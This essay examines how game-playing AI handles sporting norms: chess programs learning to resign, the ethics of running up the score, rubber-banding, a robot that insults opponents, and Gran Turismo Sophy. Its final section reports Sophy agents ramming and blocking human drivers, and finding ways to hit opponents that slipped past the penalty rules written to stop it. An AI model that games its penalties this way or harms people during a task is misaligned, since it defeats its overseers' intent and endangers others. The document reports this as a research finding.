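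The first condition can make Allie resign less or more often than the people it learned from. Suppose that a fifth of players resign on each turn in a certain kind of lost position, and that Allie predicts this perfectly. If 60 per cent of players choose the same obvious move, that move outranks resignation and Allie plays on. After ten such turns, 89 per cent of people would have resigned and Allie still would not have. If the 80 per cent who play on are instead split evenly among ten moves, each move gets only 8 per cent and Allie resigns at once. Resigning at random, with the predicted probability, would match the human rate in both cases.

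Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on 884,049 positions from games it had not seen. They left out the first five moves of each game and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Allie resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where the human player resigned (its true-positive rate) and in 0.1 per cent of the positions where the human played on (its false-positive rate).

They also put four versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, an older family of programs that imitates human moves. Two versions of Allie also searched ahead, using a method that keeps their play close to human play. The programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people, who could fill in a survey afterwards. Of those who answered, 28.9 per cent strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8 per cent for Maia. The share who strongly agreed that they had enjoyed the game was 38.6 per cent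 for Allie and 27.5 per cent for Maia. The survey is weak evidence about resignation because its questions were about the whole game and all the players knew their opponent was a bot.

Three players mentioned resignation in their comments. One, rated 1640, wrote that Allie "resigned at the exact time a human would". Another, rated 1940, had not yet got it to resign. A third, rated 2038, expected it to resign at the end of the game, but it didn't. All three had played the same version of Allie.

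### Better at moves, unable to resign

The original Maia consisted of nine programs, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that Maia predicted the exact move a human played up to 53 per cent of the time. Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, matched human moves about 38 per cent of the time.

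Maia-3, its 2026 successor, is better still at predicting human moves but does not learn to resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that it predicted 57.1 per cent of moves in Allie's test positions, while the best version of Allie predicted 55.9 per cent with more than four times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Maia-3 predicts only the next move and the result of the game. It represents a move as the square where a piece starts and the square where it lands, so it has no way to represent resignation. Anyone who wants Maia-3 to resign has to add a rule by hand, as Go programmers do.

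### The arithmetic of rare events

A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent sounds negligible, but a program has many chances to resign by mistake. Suppose a game has 40 turns on which a person would play on. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

or about 4 per cent. One game in 25 would end with a resignation that the human player would not have made at that point.

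The errors are probably not independent, since a program that wrongly resigns in one bad position would probably do the same a move later, and this lowers the share of games with an error. Forty turns at an error rate of 0.1 per cent give an average of 0.04 errors per game, so at most 4 per cent of games can contain one. If the errors always came in runs of four, only 1 per cent of games would contain any. The published rate is also rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 per cent, which makes the maximum share between 2 and 6 per cent.

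Because resignations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can also make most of a program's resignations wrong. Suppose the human player resigns in one position out of 200. In 100,000 positions, there would be 500 human resignations. Allie would catch 432 of them and would also resign in about 100 of the 99,500 positions where the human played on, a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent. Roughly 81 per cent of its resignations would match a human one. If the false-positive rate were 1 per cent, there would be 995 false alarms, and only 30 per cent of its resignations would match.

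### Adding the clock

Allie receives each player's starting time as input, but not the time they have left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested whether remaining time matters. They extended the Maia-3 design with an output that predicts whether the player will resign, then trained two copies on the same balanced set of 1.8 billion Lichess positions from 2023 to 2025. One copy received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of the last eight moves, while the other received zeros instead.

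The test set contained about 1.5 million positions from May 2026. In 7,476 of them, or 0.5 per cent, the player resigned. Precision is the share of predicted resignations that were correct, and recall is the share of actual resignations that the program predicted. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last three rows follow from the published figures:

| | With the clock | Without the clock |
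|---|---|---|
| Precision | .292 | .195 |
| Recall | .449 | .497 |
| F1 | .354 | .280 |
| Correct predictions | about 3,400 | about 3,700 |
| False alarms | about 8,100 | about 15,300 |
| False-positive rate | 0.55% | 1.03% |

Adding the clock removed nearly half of the false alarms, but the program also missed about 360 more real resignations. The higher F1 suggests a real gain, but its size is uncertain because Dziwniel and Lu trained each full version only once.

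Seeing the clock probably helps a program learn when to resign, because a player who is a queen down may still win if the opponent has three seconds left. Many games end when a player runs out of time. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports that, in 3.8 million Lichess games from January 2023, players resigned in 34.7 per cent, ran out of time in 34.0 per cent and were checkmated in 27.9 per cent. A program that can't see the clock can't easily tell a hopeless position from one where the losing player has good reason to play on.

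Giving the program the remaining time also made its pace more human. When players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, they took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The version with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the version without it predicted 3.1. Some of Allie's opponents had complained that it took a long time to move when it had only one reasonable option.

Part of the low precision may come from how Dziwniel and Lu trained the resignation output. Because resignations are so rare, they gave each one 20 times the weight of an ordinary position. If the true chance of resignation is *p*, a perfectly trained output would then be

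20*p* / (20*p* + 1 − *p*)

This exceeds one half when *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. With the usual cut-off of one half, the program predicts resignation in many positions where 19 out of 20 people would play on. A higher cut-off would raise precision and lower recall.

### Why the figures don't compare

Recall and the true-positive rate are the same quantity, but Allie's 86.4 per cent and the newer program's 44.9 per cent are not directly comparable because the tests were very different. Allie was tested only on positions from blitz games, excluding those near the end when players were short of time. Dziwniel and Lu included such positions, and 38 per cent of their positions came from bullet chess, which is even faster than blitz. The two programs also use different rules to turn probabilities into resignations, and each rule strikes its own balance between missed resignations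 and false alarms. A fair comparison would test both programs on the same positions at the same false-positive rate.

Both tests also count a predicted resignation as correct only if the player resigned on that exact move. Suppose a player loses their queen on move 30 and resigns on move 33, and a program predicts resignation on moves 31, 32 and 33. This counts as one correct prediction and two false alarms, for a precision of one third, even though few opponents would have minded a resignation on any of the three moves. The version with the clock made about 2.4 false alarms for each correct prediction, and many of these could be similarly harmless. The tests count a predicted resignation in a game that the player went on to win as the same error, although resigning there would have turned a win into a loss.

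AlphaGo Zero's designers measured the more serious error by playing some games to the end. Researchers could measure it in human records by checking the result of every game that contains a false alarm. The tests also don't account for the fact that in live play, the first prediction of resignation ends the game. A program that tends to start predicting resignation two moves before people resign will therefore usually resign two moves early.

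Siu and Istead tested Allie and their newer program, UniMaia, on the same positions. UniMaia plays according to a written description of the players and the opening, and a variant called UniMaia-Aux also predicts how the game will end. On resignation, UniMaia-Aux scored .728 on Lichess games and Allie scored .641. On games played in person, UniMaia-Aux scored .664 and Allie scored .093. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the scores for "resigned" and "did not resign" according to how common each is.

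Allie's score of .093 may reflect a mismatch between its predictions and the test, rather than an inability to apply the norms of one website elsewhere. Allie predicts only whether the player will resign on the current move, while UniMaia-Aux learned to predict whether the game will eventually end in resignation. Resignations are so rare that, on a test of the current move, a program that always answered "no" would score about .99. The much lower scores suggest that the test is about how the game eventually ends. If about three quarters of the in-person games ended in resignation, a program that always answered "no" would score about .1, almost exactly what Allie did.

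### What the records leave out

Zhang and colleagues define resignation as conceding a game "out of respect for the other player in a losing position", but their data contain no information about respect. A player who resigns to save the opponent time leaves the same record as one who resigns because they are bored or furious about a blunder, so Allie learns when people resign but nothing directly about why.

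A player's reason for resigning matters when circumstances change. If the opponent asked to continue, a courteous player might play on, while a bored player would still leave. An angry player may resign straight after losing a piece, even if the position is still playable. Allie's second condition probably blocks some of these angry resignations, since its estimate has to fall below −0.9 first. They may account for part of the 13.6 per cent of human resignations that it misses. If so, the hand-set threshold excludes some resignations that look more like anger than courtesy, which imitation alone can't do.

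Imitation also averages over people with different habits. Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1100-rated Maia to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", because it picks the average move and the players' individual mistakes tend to cancel out. This makes each Maia stronger than the players it copies. Averaging can also produce a pattern of resignation that no individual player follows. Suppose half the players at some rating never resign, and the other half resign with a probability of 0.4 on each turn in a lost position. On the first such turn, 20 per cent of all players resign. After five turns, nearly all the remaining players are people who never resign, so only about 3 per cent resign on the next turn.

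Allie's input includes all the earlier moves, so it can learn this decline. But those moves include its own, so once it has played on for five turns in a lost position, its record looks like that of someone who never resigns, which makes it even less likely to resign. This could explain why the 1940-rated player never got it to resign, though nobody has tested this explanation. Giving Allie a rating narrows the mixture of players it imitates but doesn't remove it, because players of equal strength still differ in patience and upbringing.

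Allie's resignations reflect what Lichess players did in 2022, so they are not conditional, in Bicchieri's terms, on what other players now do or expect. If Lichess players all stopped resigning tomorrow, Allie would keep resigning until someone retrained it. The custom seems to change slowly, however. In Siu and Istead's samples, resignations ended 37.4 per cent of games in March 2014 and 34.7 per cent in January 2023.

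Researchers could learn more about what these programs respond to by changing one circumstance at a time. Dziwniel and Lu did this for blunders. In positions where the player was nearly out of time, people blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves and the program on 11.4 per cent. When the program was given the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its rate fell to 9.0 per cent. The same method would show whether a program resigns sooner against a stronger opponent, or straight after a blunder. That would identify the triggers it had copied from people, but not whether those people were being polite when they resigned.

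A program also learns little from the records about how to treat a losing opponent. One 912-rated player complained that Allie seemed to be trying to take all their pieces and promote a pawn to a second queen, where a person would have gone straight for checkmate. This version always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated player, so its choice may reflect that setting more than anything it learned about manners.

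### Resigning to a learner

A program that resigns exactly when people do could still be a poor opponent for a learner. If it resigns after losing its queen, the learner wins without practising how to finish the game. Finishing is a separate skill, and more than a quarter of the Lichess games in the January 2023 sample ended in checkmate. A learner who keeps blundering in won positions can only stop by playing more of them out. Resigning in a position that isn't lost is also worse for a learner than for an expert, because the learner may believe that the position really was won.

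The program still has good reasons to resign. Zhang and colleagues want Allie to be a realistic sparring partner, and human opponents do resign. A learner who has only played to checkmate may not recognise when experienced players consider a game over. Resignation also leaves time for another game, and a learner who can already checkmate with a queen gains little from doing it again. The 2038-rated player who expected a resignation clearly saw its absence as a flaw.

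The disagreement is largely about whom the norm protects. Between two people, resigning spares the winner a dull ending and lets the loser stop. A losing program doesn't get bored, so only the winner's wishes count, and the winner may choose to play on. This favours letting the learner decide, either through a setting or by having the program offer to resign and continue if the learner declines. A program can't learn when to do this from imitation alone, because the records don't show which winners would have liked the game to continue. Conditioning on rating helps a little, since Allie can learn to play on longer at levels where people do, but it would also copy beginners who give up too early.

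If the program plays on, it has to defend well for the practice to be worth much. A 2004-rated player found Allie least human in its willingness to exchange pieces when it was a piece down. Exchanges usually make a won game easier to win, so a stubborn human defender would avoid them and wait for a mistake.

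## Holding back against a beaten opponent

The 912-rated player who complained that Allie was trying to take every piece objected to how the program won. A player who is sure of winning can keep playing as hard as before, or ease off and keep the score down. Many people call the first "running up the score" and think it unsporting.

Philosophers of sport have debated for decades whether human teams should hold back against a beaten opponent. Computer game designers have approached the question differently, because they usually want the player to beat the computer and enjoy it.

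### The anti-blowout thesis

The philosopher Nicholas Dixon named the "anti-blowout thesis" in 1992 in order to argue against it. This common view holds that maximising the margin of victory in a one-sided contest is intrinsically unsporting once victory is secure, meaning that it is wrong in itself, even without taunts or foul play. Santana (2017) explains in *Effects of Running up the Score in Sport* that a team that accepts the thesis sends on its reserves and runs down the clock.

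Dixon argues that competitive sport exists to compare athletes' abilities and to display excellence, so a team that stops trying spoils the comparison and distorts the records. He limits this argument to competitive sport, and accepts that a player with a big lead should be generous in a friendly game, which people play for pleasure.

*On Sportsmanship and Running Up the Score* (Hardman, Fox and colleagues, 1996) sets out, and then disputes, Dixon's further claim that his opponents make two mistakes about sport. The first is to believe that only winning matters. If that were true, points scored after the result was certain would serve no purpose and might look cruel. The second is to believe that a heavy defeat is a serious insult to someone's humanity or standing as an athlete. Dixon says that any defeat humiliates the loser in a weak sense, but that only shame or disgrace raises a moral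 issue, and a loser who tried hard has no cause for shame. His example is the teams that lost to the United States "Dream Team" of professional basketball stars at the 1992 Olympics. They knew they were outmatched and clearly enjoyed playing.

Dixon's argument works only if the margin of victory is evidence of ability. Flynn, in *Great Game! But Who Was Better?*, argues that a very close game cannot show which side was better, which suggests that the margin has to reach a certain size before it shows much. But extra points soon become less informative. When a football team leads 8–0, it is already clear which side is better, so a ninth goal adds little evidence.

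Hardman and colleagues defend the thesis by arguing that athletes judge themselves by comparison. In one of their examples, which Santana retells, a man makes 15 basketball shots out of 150 in a village where everyone else makes one. He thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a great professional, comes to the village. His shooting hasn't changed, but he can judge it only by what other people can do.

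They also imagine a tennis match in which the winner serves only aces and hits a winner off every return. Spectators would remember the loser's incompetence more than the winner's skill. If the winner keeps playing that hard, the loser can do nothing to look better.

In his 1998 reply, Dixon concedes that a heavy defeat can disgrace someone who lacks even basic competence, or a talented player who turns up exhausted after a party. But he attributes the disgrace to the incompetence or poor preparation, which a narrow defeat or even a win could also reveal. He sees no disgrace in an ordinary lack of skill. His reply answers the claim that a large margin is shameful well, but it is weaker against the claim that a large margin hurts the loser. A winner who can see that more points will expose a novice still seems to have a reason to stop scoring.

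In 1999, Randolph Feezell made the milder claim that running up the score is "prima facie" unsporting, meaning that there is a reason against it which other reasons can outweigh. For example, a big win in the first game of a play-off series might be justified because it could shake the opponents' confidence in later games. Feezell argued first that a bad loss makes people feel the gap between how good they are and how good they want to be. He also argued that good competition needs opponents who can challenge each other, so a team that piles up points against a beaten side fails to respect real competition.

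Dixon replied in 2000 that disappointment is an unavoidable part of losing, so the winner doesn't inflict it gratuitously. He also pointed out that baseball has no clock, so a team can come back until the last out and it's often unclear when victory is secure. This limits how often the thesis applies, but it still applies to a basketball team that leads by 60 with a minute left.

The philosophers Taylor and Johnson, whose 2014 paper Santana summarises, think the acceptability of running up the score depends on the sport. In golf or darts, one player's excellence doesn't prevent the other's, so they allow it. In basketball or hockey, a dominant side can stop its opponents from showing any skill, so they allow it between equals, but against a much weaker side only if that side has shown hubris. Running up the score may still be a concern in some sports of the first type. *‘Running’ up the score?*,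 an essay on endurance races, concludes that runners do have opportunities to "malevolently run others into the ground".

### A youth team, a World Cup match and a game of Go

In *Running-up the score*, Valentine (2022) followed a Canadian girls' ringette team called the Blues through a season in which they lost 32 of 33 games. Ringette resembles ice hockey but uses a ring instead of a puck. The 17 players were 14 or 15 years old. They lost 11–4 on average, and twice by 16 goals. Valentine watched most of their games and practices, talked to twelve players, and received survey answers from eleven.

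The season partly supports both sides of the dispute. All eleven said they had fun, and 88 per cent of the team signed up again, as Dixon might have predicted. But nine of the eleven said losing was what they enjoyed least, and some players felt frustrated, deflated or even humiliated after conceding so many goals. Hardman and colleagues suggest that people mind such defeats less when they have other sources of self-worth. Many of the Blues' parents said that the girls enjoyed playing and being with their teammates, and the losses seemed to upset the parents more.

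The players preferred opponents who held back. One team passed the ring around to keep it from the Blues, without trying to score. The Blues' captain called them "the best team to play against", and a teammate said the passing had given the Blues a chance to practise defending. Both the score and opponents' mockery humiliated the Blues. One player described some opponents' attitude as "We don't even have to try." A weaker team can welcome opponents who hold back but feel insulted if those opponents boast about it.

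This evidence comes from one recreational team, and Valentine wrote up the conversations from memory. It also doesn't test the disputed part of Dixon's view, since he thinks running up the score is much less acceptable in youth sport, where the emphasis is on fun.

High-school sport is a harder case because the players are young and the games are competitive. Christian Heritage, a school in Utah, won a girls' basketball game 108–3, reportedly without using a full-court press, an aggressive defence that many people consider unsporting for a team far ahead. First Things' *Why You Should Always Run Up the Score* complains that coaches tell young athletes to give 110 per cent and people then scold them for doing so. In Texas, Aledo led a football game 56–0 at half-time. According to CEDE Sports, someone filed a complaint against Aledo's coaches but praised the players' sportsmanship. The head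 coach said he had used a running clock and other measures to limit the score, but that telling players to ease up is "not really what you do in athletics". Both schools held back to some extent and still won by margins that people found offensive, so a team can follow a norm against certain tactics while breaking a norm against certain scores.

At the 2019 Women's World Cup, the United States beat Thailand 13–0. The tournament used goal difference to separate teams with equal points, so late goals had a sporting purpose. Dixon's argument fits this match well, both for that reason and because the players were adults in a serious competition. Feezell's milder thesis could also excuse the late goals because of their purpose. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, distinguishes complaints about the score from complaints that the Americans celebrated their late goals too enthusiastically. The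 complaint about celebrating can be right even if Dixon is right about the score, because he too requires the winner to show respect.

Suppose a Go player leads by 60 points with a quarter of the board still open. Go doesn't end at a fixed time, but the board fills up, so a lead can become safe long before the last move. Unlike the tennis player, the loser can respectably resign, and the result then has no margin. This weakens the argument that the winner needs more points to show superiority, though KataGo still plays for them because its reward depends partly on score.

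Go's handicap stones satisfy both sides of the dispute because they make the contest closer without requiring anyone to hold back. Chess players do something similar by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. Tampere University's *Unfair advantages* points out that such handicaps are unfair as competition but can make a game feel fairer. The players need to know how much they differ in skill before they start.

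### Duty in one league, insult in another

Customs differ between sports and sometimes within one league. In ringette, a lead of more than seven goals earns nothing extra in the standings. Two coaches told Valentine that teams in their league respond to a seven-goal lead by giving weaker players more time, switching positions and passing to run down the clock. Another team beat the Blues 19–3 and was obviously trying for a twentieth goal near the end. Both kinds of conduct earned the same official reward, so the difference came from each team's culture.

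In rugby, players expect both teams to try their best whatever the score. Some higher-level competitions even reward larger wins, though this has critics. A ringette coach might require a team to stop trying, but a rugby team that did so would break a norm. In baseball, people frown on stealing bases with a large lead but do not expect batters to miss on purpose. Holding back often means giving up particular tactics while otherwise playing honestly.

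People also disagree about whether they want to be spared. After an Ontario team of eight-year-olds lost a hockey game 41–0, its coach opposed a mercy rule, which ends a one-sided game early or limits the damage, because he thought it would show the children that the team was giving up. The league already capped the lead shown on the scoreboard at six, so it read 6–0 for most of the game, but this probably fooled few of the players.

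The philosopher Pam Sailors nevertheless defends mercy rules. In one of her examples, Lisa Leslie scored 101 points in the first half of a basketball game, putting her team ahead 102–24. The opposing coach did not bring the losing team back out for the second half. A mercy rule ends a game like this without requiring anyone to pretend. It also turns an unwritten norm into a written rule that a programmer can copy exactly.

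Without such a rule, how a winner eases off matters a lot. Hardman and colleagues recommend "nonpatronizing methods", such as fielding reserves, putting players in unfamiliar positions or practising new tactics. Everyone on the field still tries. Letting the opponent score is riskier because it treats them as unable to earn a goal. Taylor and Johnson say that a good handicap lets the losing side show what it can do. The KataGo variant that gives points away to win by about two fits this advice poorly, because giving points away is closer to missing an open goal on purpose than to fielding reserves.

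Opponents may not notice restraint. In one game, a team leading the Blues by seven goals switched positions and avoided shooting. The Blues didn't realise and told Valentine afterwards how much better they had played. Valentine considers this the ideal, although the Blues' pride rested partly on a mistake. Unnoticed restraint is a serious difficulty for imitation learning, because a program that learned only from scores could not distinguish that game from one in which the weaker team had improved.

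### Should computer rivals gang up on the leader?

In the Civilization games, each player builds an empire over thousands of years, usually against several computer-controlled rivals. These rivals mostly follow rules that programmers wrote by hand. Soren Johnson, who worked on the series, asked "Do we even want the AI to win?" in the announcement for his 2008 talk, *Playing to Lose* (Johnson, 2008).

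Johnson contrasted "good" AI, which is the player's opponent, with "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design. A chess program that tries to win is "good" AI, while the guards in an adventure game are "fun" AI if they give the player an interesting obstacle and then lose. A lecture from the University of Michigan lists ways to make such characters deliberately stupid, including never killing the player on the first attempt, on the grounds that the player "is, after all, supposed to win".

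Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, Johnson's later introduction to a reconstruction of the talk, places Civilization between these extremes. The game's computer opponents have to compete for territory and technology, so they can't just be obstacles. But a player who spends many hours building an empire also wants to enjoy the ending.

Players disagree about whether it is fair to combine against the leader. In a three-player board game, the two who are behind will often do this to whoever is about to win, and it is sensible for them. The first Civilization had a crude version, in which computer rivals declared war on a human who was leading by the year 1900. Johnson recounts in Designer Notes' *GD Column 7* (2009) that players felt the computer was ganging up on them, even though most would have done the same to a human leader.

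By Civilization III, the designers had made computer rivals conduct diplomacy without regard to whether an opponent was human. They also gave the rivals a tactic that skilled humans used, selling technology to poor neighbours for whatever gold they had. The computer civilisations traded freely and stayed at about the same level of technology. Players took this for a conspiracy against them, even though the rivals treated human and computer opponents alike. In Civilization IV, the designers weakened the rivals' ability to trade with each other.

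In Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Johnson says that single-player games carry an "unspoken, and often unthought, expectation" that computer rivals won't suddenly betray the human or gang up on a leader who is close to winning. People accept both from other people because they can imagine doing the same, but they don't put themselves in a computer's place. A human attacked early by the computer can also reload a saved game, which the computer cannot do.

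There is still a reasonable argument for letting computer rivals gang up on the leader. If they don't, a leading player has little to fear late in the game, and winning is weaker evidence of the player's diplomacy. Johnson's later game, Old World, makes this optional. In its Competitive AI mode, rivals come to dislike a player for winning, attack one who expands too fast, and combine against the leader near the end. A player who turns this mode on has agreed to be treated this way, much as a Go player agrees to a handicap.

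Johnson's account is a designer's judgement based on players' complaints, and players who were content may have said less. If it is right, learning norms from records of human games could mislead an agent. Those records would show people ganging up on leaders and other people putting up with it, so an agent could imitate the players perfectly and still break the norm that people apply to machines.

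### How games hide their help

Racing games often use "rubber-banding", which keeps computer-controlled cars close to the player's car. Throughout the race, the software measures the gap between them and speeds up a computer-controlled car that is too far behind or slows down one that is too far ahead.

A simple version shows what this does to a race. Let *g* be the number of metres by which the computer's car trails the human's, with a negative number meaning that it leads. Set its speed in metres per second to

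50 × (1 + 0.001*g*)

and keep it between 45 and 55. Suppose the human drives at a steady 51. Without the adjustment, the human would gain a metre every second and lead by 600 metres after ten minutes. With it, the gap settles at 20 metres, where the computer's car also reaches 51. A better driver who averages 52 gets a lead of only 40 metres. Above 55, the computer can't keep up and the human pulls away.

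The adjustment also rewards driving slowly. A human who averages 49 falls only 20 metres behind, however long the race is. This driver can then take the lead in about eight seconds by speeding up to 52 near the end. A player who works this out has little reason to drive well until the final stretch.

Designer Notes reports that players often notice rubber-banding, which then spoils their satisfaction when they win and makes them suspicious when they lose. In Sports Illustrated's *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Video Games Is Frustrating* (2013), the writer resentfully recalls early NBA Live basketball games in which any lead disappeared in the last quarter, as the player began to miss easy shots and the computer made difficult ones over two defenders.

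Players are more tolerant of help that they can see. In the Mario Kart games, drivers at the back tend to get more powerful items, including one that carries them to the middle of the field. Everyone can use these items and knows roughly how they work. Johnson therefore recommends openness. But Civilization's players also tolerated building discounts for computer rivals at higher difficulty levels, because the effect on each turn was small. They objected when a rival received a completed Wonder, an expensive building that only one civilisation can own, for free. So a gradual advantage may cause less anger than a sudden one, even if the total is similar.

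Players can suspect a computer opponent of cheating even when it plays fairly. In Puzzle Quest, a player removes matching pieces from a board and new ones fall into place at random. About 2 per cent of the time, three new pieces match and score again. Over 50 removals, the computer has a 64 per cent chance of at least one such lucky match. Many players concluded that it was cheating, although the developers insisted it was not. Johnson suggests giving these lucky matches only to the human and openly giving the computer better equipment to compensate. The game would be less even-handed but would probably seem fairer.

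Dynamic difficulty adjustment is the general name for changing a game's difficulty in response to the player. Rubber-banding does this within a race, while other systems adjust between games. For example, a designer might want the player to win 60 per cent of the time. The software records each result, raises the opponent's strength by four points after a player's win, and lowers it by six after a loss. If the player wins with probability *p*, the average change is

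4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6

which is zero when *p* is 0.6. If the player improves, the opponent gets stronger until the player is back to winning 60 per cent. The improvement no longer shows in the win rate, so the player needs some other sign of it, such as a visible rating for the opponent.

Neither method follows the norm that Dixon disputes. A ringette team that eases off keeps its win, because it waits until the result is safe. Rubber-banding helps whoever is behind while the result is still open, so it can change who wins. That may explain why the Blues welcomed opponents' restraint while players of racing games resent the computer's help, since people plausibly mind losing a fair result more than a smaller margin. The comparison is loose, because Valentine interviewed one team and Johnson drew on complaints about commercial games.

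### A robot that insults its opponent

A winner who keeps the score down can still humiliate the loser with words. Roth, Reig and colleagues, in *A Robot’s Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, tested the effect of an opponent's words at Carnegie Mellon University, using Pepper, a robot with a head, arms and a voice. Forty people each played 35 rounds of a game against it. Pepper made encouraging remarks to half of them, such as calling the person a great player, and discouraging remarks to the rest, such as calling the person a terrible player. The remarks did not depend on how well the person played, and Pepper followed the same strategy in both conditions.

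In each round, the person chose one of eight gates to attack. The screen showed the reward *R* for an unguarded gate, the penalty *Y* for a guarded one, and the probability *g* that a guard was there. The average gain from attacking a gate is

*R*(1 − *g*) − *gY*

so a perfectly rational player would always choose the gate with the highest value. People saw their results only after the last round, which kept good or bad luck from affecting their choices along the way.

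Roth and colleagues measured rationality with a number, λ. In their model, the probability of choosing a gate worth *U* is proportional to exp(λ*U*). At λ = 0 a person chooses at random, and the higher λ is, the more the person favours better gates. The best fit was 0.58 for the people Pepper encouraged and 0.51 for those it discouraged. With only two gates, one worth two points more than the other, an encouraged person would choose the better gate about 76 per cent of the time and a discouraged person about 73 per cent.

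This difference is small, and about as many people beat the robot in the encouraging condition (15 of 20) as in the discouraging one (16 of 20). Roth and colleagues give no significance test for the difference in λ. Some participants also played a second session with the opposite kind of remarks. In this smaller group's first session, the difference was reversed, with a λ of 0.39 for discouraging remarks and 0.23 for encouraging ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that insults make people play worse.

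The Pepper study is much better evidence that insults make a game less pleasant. People liked the activity less and felt less happy afterwards when the robot discouraged them, and both differences were statistically significant. One participant said the robot "kept making me doubt myself". Another disliked the remarks but did not blame the robot, because someone had programmed it that way. If others feel the same, a machine's insults could hurt people without drawing the blame that would normally mark them as wrong.

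Even friendly talk may be unwelcome. Twelve people thought the robot was trying to distract them, including four it had encouraged. No group played against a silent Pepper, so the experiment can't show whether praise helped, insults hurt, or both distracted players. Earlier players of the same game had a λ of 0.77, but they played online and were paid according to their results.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, sent its human opponents messages with its estimated chance of winning. Unlike Pepper's insults, these messages were about the actual game and contained no rude words. They could even be useful, since a team that learns its position is hopeless might concede. But a player who is losing badly may not want to hear this from the winner, and even a correct estimate can sound like gloating. Roth and colleagues' results don't show whether players would take it that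 way, because Pepper's remarks did not depend on how the game was going.

### What an agent would have to estimate

An agent that followed a norm of holding back would first need to know that the game was decided. Many game programs already estimate their chance of winning, but an estimate based on games between equal opponents can be wrong against a weaker one. Go programs have resigned handicap games too early for this reason. The agent would also need to know how much easing off might reduce its chance of winning. If the chance fell from 99.5 to 97 per cent, the agent would lose 25 more games in every thousand, and someone would have to decide whether the courtesy is worth those losses.

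The opponent's skill affects what they may want from the rest of the game, as well as their chance of winning. A beginner who is 60 points behind may need a chance to practise, while an expert in the same position may be having a bad day and want to see how the winner finishes. Game records can help the agent estimate skill, but a new player has few of them, and someone who has been holding back will look weaker than they are. The agent also has to know what kind of game this is, because Dixon's argument leads to different answers for a friendly game and a tournament between the same two people.

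The hardest thing to estimate is how the opponent will feel about being spared. The Blues liked it, the coach of the team that lost 41–0 did not want a mercy rule, and rugby players expect full effort. An agent can't infer these attitudes from the score. It could learn some of them from complaints or from players who refuse a rematch, but players who don't notice the restraint won't complain about it. Asking before the game is simpler, as Old World does with its optional mode. Asking during the game is riskier, because by offering to go easy, the agent reveals that it thinks the opponent has already lost.

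## Racing etiquette in Gran Turismo Sophy

Racing drivers need etiquette because a driver can gain a place by knocking a rival off the track. Researchers at Sony faced this problem when they trained Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races against people in the realistic driving game Gran Turismo Sport.

Just over a week before its first public race in July 2021, Sophy raced some of the best drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agents crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when anyone tried to pass. The feedback was that such agents would face expulsion from the public race for poor sportsmanship.

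### Detecting contact and judging blame

Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that racing drivers accept a small amount of unintentional contact. Human judges called stewards review incidents during the race and can penalise a driver by forcing the car to slow to 100 kilometres per hour in certain parts of the track. Their rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the context, including how a collision affects the cars just afterwards.

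People still settle questions of racing etiquette case by case. In October 2026, Takuma Miyazono, a champion who had raced against Sophy in 2021, won a Gran Turismo World Series round in Singapore after a controversial incident on the final lap. Harrison-Lord (2026) reports in *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup* that the stewards eventually judged the incident to be hard racing.

The game sent Sophy a signal when its car touched another, but the signal didn't show who was to blame. If one car brakes slightly early for a corner and the car behind hits it, the signal is the same whether the driver behind followed too closely or the driver in front braked to cause trouble.

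Sony's team considered training a classifier to predict which driver had caused a collision, but had too few collisions that people had labelled with the driver at fault. Stewards couldn't have judged every collision in training, because Sophy needed more than 45,000 hours of driving to learn to drive just one track at top speed.

One of the journal's referees doubted that the norm was so hard to state. The referee wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the paper seemed to mean only that certain collisions are not allowed, and suggested listing the desired behaviours instead. Wurman and colleagues replied that the criteria for acceptable collisions are imprecise and depend on context. Their own failed attempts to write such a list are good evidence for this.

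### Timid agents and loopholes

The team began by penalising Sophy for every collision. In tests against Polyphony's drivers, the agent was sometimes too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. The penalty applied even when an opponent caused the collision, so Sophy learned to avoid anyone who might hit it. A rival who noticed this could have gained places just by driving towards Sophy.

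To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. The agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

This made sense under the agent's objective. Sophy chose an action ten times a second, and its training discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9896 per step, so a reward ten seconds away counted for only about 35 per cent of its value. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that the agent earns one point per metre and drives at 50 metres per second. Stopping for ten seconds costs it

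5 × (1 − 0.9896¹⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.9896) ≈ 312 points

if we ignore the time it needs to speed up again. If staying in traffic carries one chance in five of an immediate collision, parking is the better choice whenever the penalty exceeds about 1,560 points.

The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They based their rules for assigning fault on the few labelled collisions they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version led to an agent that found ways to hit an opponent without triggering the penalty. This was what had gone wrong in the test before the July race. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive.

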